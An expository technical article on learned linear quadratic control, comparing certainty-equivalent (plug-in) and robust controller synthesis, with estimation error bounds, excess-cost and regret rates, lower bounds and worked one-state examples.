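# Certainty equivalence and robust synthesis in learned linear control

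## The control problem and the two ways to use an estimated model

The linear quadratic regulator (LQR) is a standard control problem in which a controller observes the full state of a linear system and chooses inputs to minimize the average of a quadratic cost on states and inputs. An engineer who knows the system's equations can quickly compute an exact solution. Often, though, the engineer has to estimate the equations from experiments. They can then design the controller as if the estimate were exactly right (certainty equivalence), or design it for the worst model in a set that should contain the true one (robust synthesis).

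### The regulator when the model is known

Time runs in discrete steps. At step t the system has a state xₜ, a list of n numbers (for a vehicle, perhaps position and speed), and the controller applies an input uₜ, a list of m numbers (perhaps engine force). The next state is

xₜ₊₁ = A∗xₜ + B∗uₜ + wₜ

The matrix A∗ describes how the state would evolve with no input, and B∗ describes how inputs push it. The term wₜ is random noise, Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation σ in each direction, and independent from step to step. Stars mark true values. The cost J is the long-run average of

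xₜᵀQxₜ + uₜᵀRuₜ

where the engineer chooses the matrices Q and R. A large Q makes deviations from zero expensive and a large R makes effort expensive.

The best controller is linear feedback, u = Kx, where the fixed matrix K is called the gain. Substituting this into the first equation gives xₜ₊₁ = (A∗ + B∗K)xₜ + wₜ, so the closed-loop matrix A∗ + B∗K multiplies the state at every step. The gain is stabilising if this matrix's spectral radius, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, is below one, because the effects of old disturbances then die out. Otherwise they accumulate and the average cost is infinite. Even with a stabilising gain, powers of the closed-loop matrix can grow for a while before they decay. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Mania, Tu and Recht, 2019) therefore includes a separate constant for this transient growth in its bounds.

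The optimal gain comes from the Riccati equation, a matrix equation for an unknown P∗:

P∗ = Q + A∗ᵀP∗A∗ − A∗ᵀP∗B∗(R + B∗ᵀP∗B∗)⁻¹B∗ᵀP∗A∗

K∗ = −(R + B∗ᵀP∗B∗)⁻¹B∗ᵀP∗A∗

The quantity xᵀP∗x is the extra future cost, under the best control, of being at x now instead of at zero. The equation computes it as the state's cost today (Q), plus the same quantity for the state the system would move to with no input, minus what the best input saves. The lowest achievable average cost is σ² times the trace of P∗ (the sum of its diagonal entries), so a large P∗ means the system is hard to control.

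A system with one state and one input, where A∗, B∗, Q, R and σ all equal 1, illustrates typical magnitudes. Without control, the state follows a random walk and its variance grows without limit. The Riccati equation reduces to P² − P − 1 = 0, so P is about 1.62, the optimal gain is −0.618, and the closed loop multiplies the state by 0.382 at each step.

### Estimating the model

Now suppose that A∗ and B∗ are unknown. *On the Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Dean, Mania and colleagues, 2017) estimates them from N independent experiments, each of which starts from the zero state and runs for T steps with random Gaussian inputs. The estimate (Â, B̂) is the pair of matrices (A, B) that minimizes the sum of the squared one-step prediction errors ‖xₜ₊₁ − Axₜ − Buₜ‖². This is ordinary linear regression of the next state on the current state and input.

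The error of this estimate shrinks like 1/√N. If the matrix Z contains all the recorded states and inputs and the matrix W contains all the noise, the estimation error is (ZᵀZ)⁻¹ZᵀW. The diagonal entries of ZᵀZ are sums of squares, so they grow in proportion to N. The entries of ZᵀW are sums of terms with random signs, which partly cancel, so they grow only like √N. Their ratio shrinks like 1/√N, so halving the error takes four times as many experiments.

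There is a snag, since states within one experiment depend on earlier noise and so Z and W are not independent. Dean and colleagues get round it in their theorem by keeping only the last transition of each experiment. They then show that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖B̂ − B∗‖ ≤ 16 (σ/σᵤ) √((n + 2m) log(36/δ) / N)

once N is at least 8(n + m) + 16 log(4/δ). Here σᵤ is the standard deviation of the test inputs, and the norm is the operator norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. The bound for Â has the same form, except that σᵤ gives way to a measure of how strongly inputs and noise together excite the direction of the state that is hardest to move. A direction that the experiments scarcely stir stays poorly known. In what follows ε stands for a number that bounds both errors, ‖Â − A∗‖ and ‖B̂ − B∗‖.

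Knowing how wrong the estimate might be is a separate task from making it. A confidence set is a set of models, built from the data, that contains the true one with a stated probability, provided its assumptions hold (here, that the system really is linear and the noise really is Gaussian). The simplest version allows every model within given distances of Â and B̂. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, use an ellipsoid instead. They write θ for the list of all d entries of A and B, and admit every θ with

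(θ − θ̂)ᵀ (N F̂) (θ − θ̂) ≤ 16(d + log(2/δ))

where F̂ is an estimate of the Fisher information, a measure of how precisely an experiment determines each combination of parameters. The ellipsoid is narrow where the data are informative and long where they are not.

The constants in such theorems are very loose. With three states, three inputs, δ = 0.05 and test inputs as strong as the noise, the bound on B̂ above falls to 0.1 only after about 1.5 million experiments. Dean and colleagues therefore also propose a bootstrap, which simulates many fresh datasets from the fitted model, refits the model to each, and uses a high percentile of the refits' distances from the original fit as the error. This gives usable sets, but with a weaker guarantee. They recommend the theoretical bounds for mission-critical systems.

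### The two design rules

Write J(A, B, K) for the cost of running the gain K on the system (A, B), and G for the confidence set. The two rules are:

- Certainty equivalence: choose the K that minimises J(Â, B̂, K).
- Robust synthesis: choose the K that minimises the largest value of J(A, B, K) over all (A, B) in G.

To compute the certainty-equivalent controller, also known as the plug-in or nominal controller, one solves the Riccati equation with Â and B̂ in place of the true matrices. The robust problem has no such formula. Classic methods for it generally lead to nonconvex optimisation, and Dean and colleagues instead use a reformulation called system level synthesis to solve a tractable but more cautious substitute. Fujinami and colleagues also change the objective. Their robust rule minimises the worst-case gap between the controller's cost and the best possible cost for each model.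 They call this choice nonstandard and make it because it simplifies the analysis. A model with a high cost under any controller can dominate a worst-case cost, but it contributes to a worst-case gap only the amount by which the controller's cost exceeds the best possible cost for that model.

The performance measure for both rules is excess cost, J(A∗, B∗, K̂) − J(A∗, B∗, K∗), which is the cost of the learned controller on the true system minus the cost of the best controller for that system. If K̂ fails to stabilise the true system, the excess cost is infinite, so a finite bound can hold only once the estimate is good enough to rule that out. A bound's burn-in is the amount of data needed before it applies. Fujinami and colleagues stress that the burn-in conditions in these theorems are sufficient but not necessary, so a controller may perform well with less data.

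In the one-state example, suppose the engineer knows that B∗ = 1, estimates Â = 1, and has a confidence set for A∗ running from 0.3 to 1.7. The plug-in gain is −0.618, as before, and the gain with the lowest worst-case cost over the set is −1. Their costs on the true system depend on where A∗ lies in the set.

| True A∗ | Best possible cost | Plug-in cost | Robust cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.05 | 1.54 | 3.92 |
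| 1.0 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 2.00 |
| 1.2 | 1.95 | 2.09 | 2.08 |
| 1.5 | 2.63 | 6.22 | 2.67 |
| 1.6 | 2.90 | 38.7 | 3.13 |
| 1.7 | 3.20 | infinite | 3.92 |

If the estimate is right, the robust controller's cost is about 24% above the optimum. The excess is much larger if the true system is more stable than the estimate. The plug-in controller performs well over most of the range, but its performance deteriorates very fast as A∗ nears 1.618, where the closed loop becomes unstable. An error margin of 0.6 on a coefficient of 1 is generous, but one-state systems tolerate large errors. Dean and colleagues simulate a larger system on which the plug-in design is often unstable even with plenty of data.

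### Two meanings of certainty equivalence

The name certainty equivalence is older than this use and belongs to a different theorem, which the economist Herbert Simon published in 1956. Theil (1957), in *A Note on Certainty Equivalence in Dynamic Planning*, showed that if the objective is quadratic, the relations are linear and the uncertainty is additive, a planner's best first-period action is the same as if every uncertain quantity were equal to its mean. In a contribution to *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, Theil attributes the first-period theorem to Simon and the generalisation to himself.

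To sketch the proof, suppose the next state is s + w, where s is the part the controller can steer and w is noise with mean zero. The expected value of (s + w)² is s² plus the variance of w. The input doesn't affect that variance, so the controller can ignore it when choosing the input. QuantEcon's *Certainty Equivalence*, a lecture with code, checks this numerically on a one-state problem. As the standard deviation of the noise rises from 0 to 3, the optimal gain stays the same, while the cost rises with the noise variance.

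In linear quadratic Gaussian (LQG) control, the controller has only noisy, partial measurements of the state. By the theorem, the optimal control law for a known state remains optimal when the controller's best estimate replaces the true state. van de Water and Willems (1981), in *The Certainty Equivalence Property in Stochastic Control Theory*, prove this in discrete time and are unusually careful about what "replace by the mean" means. In one of their examples, a random coefficient a multiplies the state, and the only cost is the square of the final state. Replacing a with its mean gives the optimal control. But if the same coefficient is written as c², replacing c with its mean gives a different, wrong control, although the system has not changed. They avoid this problem by finding the best control for each possible outcome of the randomness, as if that outcome were known, and then averaging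 those controls given the observations.

All of this assumes that A∗ and B∗ are known. The learning rule replaces unknown parameters by their estimates, and the theorem does not cover that. With the plug-in gain K̂ the true system obeys

xₜ₊₁ = (A∗ + B∗K̂)xₜ + wₜ

xₜ₊₁ = (Â + B̂K̂)xₜ + [(A∗ − Â) + (B∗ − B̂)K̂]xₜ + wₜ

The size of the noise wₜ does not depend on the controller. The error in square brackets multiplies the state, and part of it also multiplies the gain. Its effect therefore grows with the state and recurs at every step, which is how feedback can turn a modest error into instability. The variance argument fails for the same reason. If A and B are uncertain, the variance of the next state depends on xₜ and uₜ, so the controller can no longer ignore it.

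The learning rule may still be good, but it needs its own justification. Malinvaud (1969), in *First Order Certainty Equivalence*, calls the old theorem's conditions "rather specific", though an approximate version of the theorem exists for smooth problems that violate them. Hansen and Sargent, in *“Certainty Equivalence” and “Model Uncertainty”*, find that a similar split between optimising and forecasting also holds for a decision maker who wants a rule robust to errors in the model. The decision maker's distrust of the model enters only at the forecasting step.

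### Where the two approaches come from

Engineers used the learning rule for decades before anyone proved a finite-data bound on its excess cost. Åström and Wittenmark (1973), in *On Self-Tuning Regulators*, combined a least-squares estimator with a regulator computed from the estimated model, for systems with one input, one output and constant but unknown parameters. Their main theorems assume that the parameter estimates converge, and don't describe how the closed loop behaves before they do. *Self tuning regulators* (1975) reports extensive industrial trials of such regulators and mentions a long list of open problems about the strange behaviour of some adaptive algorithms.

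Robust control developed from about 1980, partly in response to the discovery that optimal LQG controllers can have almost no tolerance for model error. Its practitioners take a nominal model and a bounded set of possible errors, and look for a controller that is stable for all of them. When Dean and colleagues wrote their 2017 paper, there were powerful methods for structured errors, but they knew of no result that bounded the loss of performance in terms of the size of the error. There was also little classical theory on how many experiments it takes to make the set small. Their paper addressed both questions, going from raw data to a guaranteed cost. Certainty equivalence and robust synthesis are both still in use. In *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) list certainty-equivalent and robust LQR side by side as designs to pair with a model fitted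 by linear regression.

The two camps can agree on the estimate, its error rate and the confidence set, but they disagree about whether the confidence set should influence the choice of K. Mania and colleagues prove that the plug-in controller's excess cost falls with ε², where the earlier guarantee for robust synthesis fell only with ε, but they add that the plug-in guarantee applies only when ε is much smaller. The choice between the two methods therefore depends on whether the N experiments an engineer can run make the estimate accurate enough to be treated as true, or whether the design still has to allow for error.

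## The case for treating the estimate as true

The case for certainty equivalence starts from the fact that a smooth function has zero slope at its minimum. For a fixed true system, the cost J(A∗, B∗, K) is a smooth function of the gain K, minimized at K∗, so a gain slightly off K∗ raises the cost only in proportion to the square of the gain error. If a model error of size ε causes a gain error of about the same size, the excess cost is of order ε², and halving the model error cuts the excess cost to a quarter.

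The one-state system with A∗, B∗, Q, R and σ all equal to 1 follows this pattern closely. Suppose the engineer knows that B∗ = 1 but overestimates A∗.

| Estimate Â | Error in Â | Error in P̂ | Error in K̂ (absolute) | Excess cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 0.05 | 0.075 | 0.042 | 0.0052 |
| 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.156 | 0.085 | 0.021 |
| 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.334 | 0.175 | 0.084 |
| 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.762 | 0.368 | 0.354 |

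As the model error doubles from row to row, the errors in P̂ and K̂ roughly double and the excess cost roughly quadruples. A 40% error in Â raises the cost by only 22%.

The estimated model is much worse for predicting the cost than for choosing the gain. With Â = 1.1, the predicted cost of the plug-in controller is 1.77, while its actual cost is 1.64 and the best possible cost is 1.62. The prediction is off by 0.13, but using the plug-in gain raises the actual cost by only 0.02. The prediction error is of order ε because its first-order term does not cancel.

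### From model error to excess cost

Mania and colleagues prove the ε² rate for systems of any size by tracking how the estimation error affects the design calculation. They first show that the Riccati equation's solution for the estimated model, P̂, is within f(ε) of P∗, where f(ε) is of order ε for small ε.

No single function f works for every system. Suppose that A∗ = 1 and B∗ is a tiny number ε. The estimate B̂ = 0 is only ε away, but in the estimated model the input has no effect, so no gain stabilises it and P̂ does not exist. The function f must therefore depend on the system, and Mania and colleagues derive two versions of it. The first covers every stabilisable system, meaning any system with at least one stabilising gain. The second covers only controllable systems, in which suitable inputs can drive the state from any point to any other in at most n steps. Controllability is a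 stronger assumption, but it can give a tighter bound. One of their examples has two states and two inputs, and the second input has a small strength β. As β shrinks, the first version grows like ε/β⁴ and the second like ε/β³.

The next step is from P̂ to the gain. In state x, the best input u minimises

½uᵀRu + ½(Ax + Bu)ᵀP(Ax + Bu)

which is half the sum of today's effort and the future cost of the state that u leads to. Putting Â, B̂ and P̂ in place of the true matrices changes the slope of this function by an amount of order f(ε). Its minimum can't move far as a result, because the function curves upwards at least as strongly as the term with R does. The distance is at most the change in slope divided by the smallest curvature. If the engineer has scaled the costs so that the smallest eigenvalue of R is at least 1, this gives

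‖K̂ − K∗‖ ≤ 7Γ∗³ f(ε)

where Γ∗ is one plus the largest of the norms of A∗, B∗, P∗ and K∗.

K̂ must also stabilise the true system. Let γ be less than one and at least the spectral radius of the optimal closed-loop matrix, and let τ be the smallest constant for which the k-th power of that matrix has norm at most τγᵏ for every k. A large τ means strong transient growth. If the gain error is small enough relative to (1 − γ)/τ, the powers of A∗ + B∗K̂ also decay, at the slower rate (1 + γ)/2.

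The last ingredient is an exact formula, which Mania and colleagues take from earlier work by Fazel and others. For every stabilising K,

J(A∗, B∗, K) − J(A∗, B∗, K∗) = tr( Σ(K) (K − K∗)ᵀ (R + B∗ᵀP∗B∗) (K − K∗) )

where Σ(K) is the long-run covariance of the state under K. The gain error appears twice in the product and there is no term in which it appears once. In the one-state system the right-hand side is 2.618(K − K∗)²/(1 − (1 + K)²). For K = −1 this equals 0.38, which is the extra cost that the robust controller incurred in the previous section when the estimate was exactly right.

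Combining these bounds gives their Theorem 1. If there are no more inputs than states (m ≤ n), then

J(A∗, B∗, K̂) − J(A∗, B∗, K∗) ≤ 200 σ² m Γ∗⁹ · τ²/(1 − γ²) · f(ε)²

as long as ε is small enough to keep the right-hand side below σ². The factor 200 is 4 × 7² rounded up. The ninth power comes from squaring the Γ∗³ in the gain bound and multiplying by another Γ∗³, which bounds the norm of R + B∗ᵀP∗B∗. Since ε shrinks like 1/√N, the excess cost shrinks like 1/N, whereas the linear bound of Dean and colleagues gives only 1/√N.

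The theorem also accounts for a pattern in Dean and colleagues' simulations. When the estimates were good, a robust design that guaranteed only stability did better than one that guaranteed both stability and performance. Mania and colleagues explain that when ε is small, the stability-only design's robustness constraint stops binding, so the procedure in effect returns the plug-in controller.

Mania and colleagues note that their theorem requires a much smaller ε than the guarantee for Dean and colleagues' robust controller. The theorem's bound is also far more sensitive to the difficulty of the system. With the version of f for controllable systems, it contains Γ∗¹⁵, while the leading term of the robust bound contains Γ∗². Mania and colleagues compare this to stochastic gradient descent, which converges faster on strongly convex problems but only if the user has good values for the problem's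 constants. They conclude that the fast rate has drawbacks and that robustness is important when the uncertainty is moderate.

### A bound that depends on P∗

The quantities τ, γ and Γ∗ are awkward to interpret together. Simchowitz and Foster (2020), in *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR*, replace them with the norm of P∗, which already measures how hard the system is to control. They scale the problem so that R and the noise covariance are identity matrices and Q is at least the identity. If the errors in Â and B̂ are both at most 1/(54‖P∗‖⁵) in operator norm, then

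J(A∗, B∗, K̂) − J(A∗, B∗, K∗) ≤ 142 ‖P∗‖⁸ ε_F²

Here ε_F is the larger of the two errors, measured in the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries). The result holds for every stabilisable system, even if the system is not controllable.

Their proof moves along the straight line from the true model to the estimate and tracks the Riccati solution P on the way. The speed at which P changes depends on how large P currently is, and under their scaling it is at most 4ε‖P‖³. The norm of P therefore can't outgrow a number z that starts at ‖P∗‖ and obeys dz/dt = 4εz³, where t runs from 0 at the true model to 1 at the estimate. The solution of this equation is

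z(t) = ‖P∗‖ / √(1 − 8‖P∗‖²εt)

It stays finite up to t = 1 if 8‖P∗‖²ε < 1. Every model on the line, including the estimate, is then stabilisable, and P̂ is not much larger than P∗. Simchowitz and Foster call this the self-bounding ODE method. They also give a version of the condition that the engineer can check from the estimate and a bound on its error, without knowing P∗.

The constants remain very loose. For the one-state system, the multiplier of f(ε)² in Theorem 1 of Mania and colleagues is about 1.35 million, and Simchowitz and Foster's bound is about 6,700ε². When both parameters have errors of size ε and ε is small, the actual worst-case loss is about 3.7ε². The theorems establish the rate and show which systems are difficult, but their bounds are far larger than the likely loss.

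### Why no other design rule has a better rate

The single number ε doesn't distinguish between estimation errors of the same size, even though some hardly affect the controller. A more precise account needs two matrices. The first is FI, the Fisher information of a single experiment, which also shaped the confidence ellipsoid in the previous section. The second is the cost Hessian H. If K(θ) is the gain that would be optimal were the parameters θ true, then H is the matrix of second derivatives of J(A∗, B∗, K(θ)) with respect to θ, evaluated at the true value θ∗. It measures how much the true cost rises when the engineer designs for slightly wrong parameters.

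Near θ∗ the excess cost is approximately ½(θ̂ − θ∗)ᵀH(θ̂ − θ∗), with no linear term because the slope is zero. After N experiments the covariance of the estimation error is approximately FI⁻¹/N. Averaging over that error gives

expected excess cost ≈ tr(H FI⁻¹) / (2N)

The trace adds up how costly errors are, weighted by how uncertain the data leave the parameters.

To work this out for the one-state system, let both of its parameters be unknown, and call them a and b, with true values of 1. Differentiating the Riccati equation shows that for small errors

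K̂ − K∗ ≈ −0.829(â − 1) + 0.276(b̂ − 1)

An error in a moves the gain three times as far as an equal error in b, and in the opposite direction. A larger a makes the system less stable, so it needs stronger feedback, while a larger b makes the input more powerful, so weaker feedback is enough. Overestimating a by 0.1 and b by 0.3 therefore does almost no harm, since the plug-in gain is −0.608 and the optimal gain is −0.618.

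The excess cost is about 3.07 times the squared gain error. Taking second derivatives gives

H = [ 4.21  −1.40 ; −1.40  0.47 ]

where the semicolon separates the rows. Now suppose that each experiment starts from zero and runs for 10 steps, with random inputs as strong as the noise. The inputs are independent of the state, so FI is diagonal. Its entry for b is the sum of the expected squared inputs, which is 10. Its entry for a is the sum of the expected squared states. After t steps the state has variance 2t, and adding this up for t from 0 to 9 gives 90. So

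tr(H FI⁻¹) = 4.21/90 + 0.47/10 = 0.047 + 0.047 = 0.094

An error in a adds nine times as much cost as an equal error in b, but these experiments provide nine times as much information about a, so the two contribute equally to the expected excess cost. That excess is about 0.047/N, or about 0.0005 after 100 experiments, against a cost of 1.62. If each experiment lasts 20 steps instead, the information about a rises to 380 and the information about b to 20, and b accounts for two thirds of the trace.

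*Task-Optimal Exploration in Linear Dynamical Systems* (Wagenmaker, Simchowitz and Jamieson, 2021) proves that no rule can do much better than certainty equivalence with the same data. The result concerns the worst case over a small neighbourhood of the true system that shrinks as the data grow. No useful lower bound can hold for a single system, because a rule that ignores the data and always returns the same gain has zero excess cost on the system for which that gain is optimal.

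Their data come from one run of T steps rather than N separate experiments, so in their trace the average covariance matrix of states and inputs, Γ, plays the part of FI. They prove two bounds:

- With probability at least 1 − δ, the plug-in controller's excess cost is at most a constant times σ² log(n/δ) tr(HΓ⁻¹)/T.
- For any design rule, the worst expected excess cost in the neighbourhood is at least (σ²/3) tr(HΓ⁻¹)/T.

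Both bounds hold up to terms that vanish faster than 1/T. For the lower bound, Wagenmaker and colleagues show that one can use any controller with low excess cost to recover an estimate of θ that is accurate in the directions that H weights heavily. A rule that beat the bound would therefore yield an impossibly accurate estimate. The theorem assumes that the system is stable without control, T is large, and the experiments excite the system sufficiently. Fujinami and colleagues restate the bound for N separate experiments as tr(H FI⁻¹)/N, up to constants.

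*The Fundamental Limitations of Learning Linear-Quadratic Regulators* (Lee, Ziemann and colleagues, 2023) gives a related lower bound that is less exact but easier to interpret. For N experiments of T steps, the bound has the form G/(8NTL). G is large if small changes in the parameters cause large changes in the optimal gain, and L is large if such changes in the parameters are easy to detect from the data. The bound follows from Van Trees' inequality, which limits how accurately anyone can estimate a quantity from data when the parameters are random.

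The lower bound identifies systems on which every method that learns from such data will perform poorly. In one example, the next state is (1 − g) times the current state plus g times the input, plus noise. When g is small, the state barely decays by itself and the input barely moves it. The bound tends to infinity as g goes to zero. Lee and colleagues also find families of systems in which the bound grows exponentially with the number of states. In better-behaved families it scales as nm/(NT), which matches the known upper bound for certainty equivalence when there are no more inputs than states.

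These results make certainty equivalence hard to beat once data are plentiful, but they don't show that robust synthesis converges slowly, because the comparison between ε and ε² was between two upper bounds. Fujinami and colleagues have since proved a 1/N rate for their robust rule too. Their bound replaces the trace with d‖H FI⁻¹‖, which is at least as large, where d is the number of parameters. They conjecture that this gap reflects a real difference in performance, but they have no lower bound to prove it.

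The trace can also guide the choice of experiments. Wagenmaker and colleagues propose an algorithm that fits a model, chooses the next inputs to minimise the estimated trace, and repeats. In one of their examples, all directions of the state behave alike, but deviations in one of them are penalised much more heavily. The algorithm focuses its experiments on what matters for that direction, and its excess cost is n times smaller than with experiments designed to make the whole model accurate.

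### Learning while controlling

In many applications there is no separate experimental phase, and the controller has to run the system while it learns. The usual measure is then regret, the total cost over T steps minus T times the best possible average cost. A simple method recomputes the plug-in gain from time to time and adds random noise to every input, with standard deviation s:

uₜ = K̂xₜ + noise

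The noise is necessary because feedback hides part of the model. If the input is always exactly K∗xₜ, then the data cannot distinguish the true system from

A = A∗ − ΔK∗,  B = B∗ + Δ

for any matrix Δ, since A + BK∗ equals A∗ + B∗K∗. In the one-state system, a = 1.062 and b = 1.1 give the same closed-loop coefficient, 0.382, as the true values. Yet the best gain for that alternative is −0.639 rather than −0.618.

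Noise has its own cost, which is proportional to s² at each step. In return, the estimation error after T steps is about 1/(s√T). With constants left out, the regret has one term for the imperfect gain and one for the noise. If the excess cost is linear in the estimation error, then

regret ≈ T · 1/(s√T) + T · s² = √T/s + Ts²

and if it is quadratic, then

regret ≈ T · 1/(s²T) + T · s² = 1/s² + Ts²

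Raising s shrinks the gain term and increases the noise term. Up to a constant factor, the best choice of s makes them equal. In the linear case, √T/s = Ts² gives s³ = 1/√T, so s² = T^(−1/3) and the regret is of order T^(2/3). In the quadratic case, 1/s² = Ts² gives s² = T^(−1/2), and the regret is of order √T. Over a million steps, ignoring constants, the regret is 10,000 in the linear case and 1,000 in the quadratic case.

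Dean and colleagues proved the T^(2/3) regret rate for their robust controller in a follow-up paper. The √T rate follows from a theorem by Mania and colleagues. They credit Faradonbeh and colleagues with observing earlier that certainty equivalence with random exploration achieves this rate. A more elaborate method, which acts on the most favourable plausible model, already had √T regret, but it required repeatedly solving a nonconvex problem that had no known efficient algorithm.

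Faradonbeh and colleagues had conjectured that the regret could grow only with the logarithm of T. Simchowitz and Foster disprove this. To have low regret on every system near the true one, the learner must tell these systems apart, which requires departing from K∗ and so adds regret. They prove that the best achievable regret is of order √(m²nT), up to logarithmic factors, and that a plug-in method achieves it by updating its estimates after periods of doubling length. Mania and colleagues' guarantee had been √((n + m)³T), which is much larger when there are many more states than inputs. However, Simchowitz and Foster's algorithm needs a stabilising controller to start with.

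The cost formula gives actual numbers for the one-state system. Consider a period of τ steps that follows τ steps of data, with the same noise level in both. If the estimate is reasonably accurate, the regret for the period is about

1.8 + 0.17/s² + 2.62 s²τ

The 1.8 comes from errors in estimating the closed-loop coefficient a + bK, which can be estimated from the system's own noise. The term 0.17/s² comes from errors in estimating b, which requires the added noise. For a million steps, the best s is about 0.016 and the regret is about 1,340. The lowest possible total cost over those steps is about 1.6 million, so learning adds less than 0.1%.

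An engineer who wants the best final controller should explore more than an algorithm with regret of order √T does. Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that such an algorithm produces a final controller with excess cost of order at least 1/√T, whereas experiments dedicated to learning reduce the excess cost to order 1/T.

### Smooth nonlinear systems

If the engineer knows b in the one-state example, the term 0.17/s² disappears. The engineer then has no reason to add noise, and each period adds about 1.8 to the regret, however long it is. Because the periods double in length, the total regret grows with the logarithm of T.

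Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Nonlinear Control*, extend this idea to systems of the form

xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ, φ∗) + wₜ

where the engineer knows the smooth function f but not the parameters φ∗. Their main condition is that the optimal policy is persistently exciting. This means that running it produces enough information to determine every parameter, or in mathematical terms that its Fisher information matrix has no zero eigenvalues. The regret then grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of episodes. Without the condition they prove a bound that grows with the square root of the number of interactions. LQR with both A∗ and B∗ unknown generally violates the condition, in line with Simchowitz and Foster's lower bound. LQR with a known B∗ satisfies it, and so does LQR with a known A∗ if the rows of K∗ are linearly independent.

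Their algorithm first explores for a number of episodes and draws a ball around the resulting estimate. It then runs the plug-in policy for its current estimate with no added noise. At the end of each episode, it adjusts the estimate by one gradient step on the prediction error and moves it back into the ball if it has left.

Wang and colleagues test the algorithm in two simulations where the form of the model is exactly right. The first is a two-dimensional system with an unknown two-dimensional parameter. Over 3,000 episodes of 10 steps, the regret grew roughly as a polynomial in the logarithm of the number of episodes. The second is a cart balancing a pole, with five unknown physical parameters and a neural network as the policy. Within 300 episodes of 20 steps, the cost approached that of a policy trained on the true parameters. The regret in this test did not follow the predicted logarithmic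 curve, which they attribute to noisy cost measurements and imperfect training of the network. They also chose the length of the exploration phase and the size of the ball by hand rather than from the theorem.

Certainty equivalence in the older sense, which treats an estimate of the state rather than of the model as true, also extends to nonlinear systems. Bozkurt, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) bound the resulting loss in *Sub-optimality bounds for certainty equivalent policies in partially observed systems*.

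Wang and colleagues' theorem assumes that every policy the algorithm might run has a bounded cost, so an occasional bad policy does limited damage. This assumption is often reasonable for episodes of fixed length. But the LQR problem has no final step, and an engineer with little data cannot assume the cost is bounded, because the plug-in gain may fail to stabilise the system.

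## The case for designing against the estimation error

A controller that fails to stabilise the system has infinite cost, and a fast average rate does not help the engineer who ends up with one. That engineer has a single dataset and needs to know whether the gain computed from it will work on the real system. Supporters of robust synthesis therefore want a design with a guarantee that holds at whatever estimation error the experiments have reached.

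Dean and colleagues built such a method and named it Coarse-ID control, where ID stands for identification. It fits the model by least squares, bounds the error with either the theorem or the bootstrap, and then solves a convex optimisation problem that takes both the estimate and the error bound as inputs. (In a convex problem every local minimum is a global one, so standard software can solve it reliably.)

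### Choosing responses instead of a gain

The cost is not a convex function of the gain K, which makes it hard to optimise K directly against a set of models. System level synthesis gets round this by changing the unknowns. When a linear controller runs on the estimated model, every state and input is a weighted sum of past noise:

xₜ = Φx(1)wₜ₋₁ + Φx(2)wₜ₋₂ + …

uₜ = Φu(1)wₜ₋₁ + Φu(2)wₜ₋₂ + …

The matrix Φx(k) is the state's response to a disturbance k steps later, and Φu(k) is the input's. The engineer optimises these responses and works out the controller from them afterwards. They have to be consistent with the estimated model, which means that

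Φx(1) = I,  Φx(k+1) = ÂΦx(k) + B̂Φu(k)

These equations are linear in the responses, and the cost is a weighted sum of their squares, so the problem is convex. In the one-state example, the plug-in gain produces state responses of 1, 0.382, 0.146 and so on, and input responses of −0.618 times these. The lists are infinite, so in practice Dean and colleagues cut them off after a fixed number of steps.

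So far this only reproduces the plug-in controller. Model error again acts as an additional disturbance,

(A∗ − Â)xₜ + (B∗ − B̂)uₜ

which feeds back into itself through the state. Suppose that each trip round the loop multiplies the size of the disturbance by at most η, where size means the square root of its total energy. If η is below one, all the trips together multiply the original disturbance by at most

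1 + η + η² + … = 1/(1 − η)

so the loop remains stable. This is the small-gain argument. It also limits the cost, because

√J(A∗, B∗, K) ≤ √J(Â, B̂, K) / (1 − η)

The factor η depends on both the controller and the error. The H-infinity norm of the two stacked responses, ‖Φ‖, is the largest factor by which the loop can amplify a disturbance. If both estimation errors are at most ε, η is at most √2 ε‖Φ‖. A controller that responds to disturbances without large or prolonged swings in the state and input therefore tolerates a larger model error.

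The robust design problem is to minimise the right-hand side of the cost bound. For each fixed η, the engineer solves a convex problem, minimising the cost on the estimated model subject to √2 ε‖Φ‖ ≤ η, and then searches over η between 0 and 1. The result is a controller with a certified upper bound on its true cost. If no controller satisfies the constraint for any η below 1, the problem has no solution, and the engineer learns that more data is needed, which the plug-in calculation would not show.

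In the one-state example with B∗ known, η is the error in Â divided by one minus the absolute closed-loop coefficient. The plug-in gain gives a closed-loop coefficient of 0.382, so it tolerates any error smaller than 0.618. A gain of −1 makes the coefficient zero, so it tolerates any error smaller than 1.

### The guarantee and its proof

As Mania and colleagues restate it, the theorem says that the robust controller K̂ satisfies

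J(A∗, B∗, K̂) − J∗ ≤ 10(1 + ‖K∗‖)Ψ∗J∗ε + terms of order ε²

whenever ε ≤ 1/[5(1 + ‖K∗‖)Ψ∗]. Here J∗ is the best possible cost, and its presence makes this a bound on the relative loss. The factor 1 + ‖K∗‖ covers the two routes by which model error gets in, since an error in A multiplies the state and an error in B multiplies the input K∗x. Ψ∗ is the H-infinity norm of the optimal closed loop from disturbance to state. It is large when even the best controller lets disturbances linger or grow for a while before they decay. The theorem needs the true system to be stabilisable but not controllable.

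The number ζ = ε(1 + ‖K∗‖)Ψ∗ combines these factors and bounds the loop gain of the model error under the optimal controller. The theorem applies for ζ up to 1/5.

The proof rests on the fact that K∗, although the engineer doesn't know it, is one of the candidates in the robust problem. The small-gain argument also works in the other direction, from the true system to the estimate, so the cost of K∗ on the estimated model satisfies √J(Â, B̂, K∗) ≤ √J∗/(1 − ζ). And K∗ meets the robustness constraint with η = √2 ζ/(1 − ζ). The robust program picks the candidate with the lowest certified cost, so its choice is certified to do at least as well as K∗:

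√J(A∗, B∗, K̂) ≤ √J∗ / (1 − (1 + √2)ζ)

For ζ up to 1/5, the right-hand side is at most (1 + 5ζ)√J∗. Squaring this gives the coefficient of 10 in the theorem, plus a remainder of 25ζ²J∗. Dean and colleagues' version has a coefficient of 5 because it is stated for the square root of the cost.

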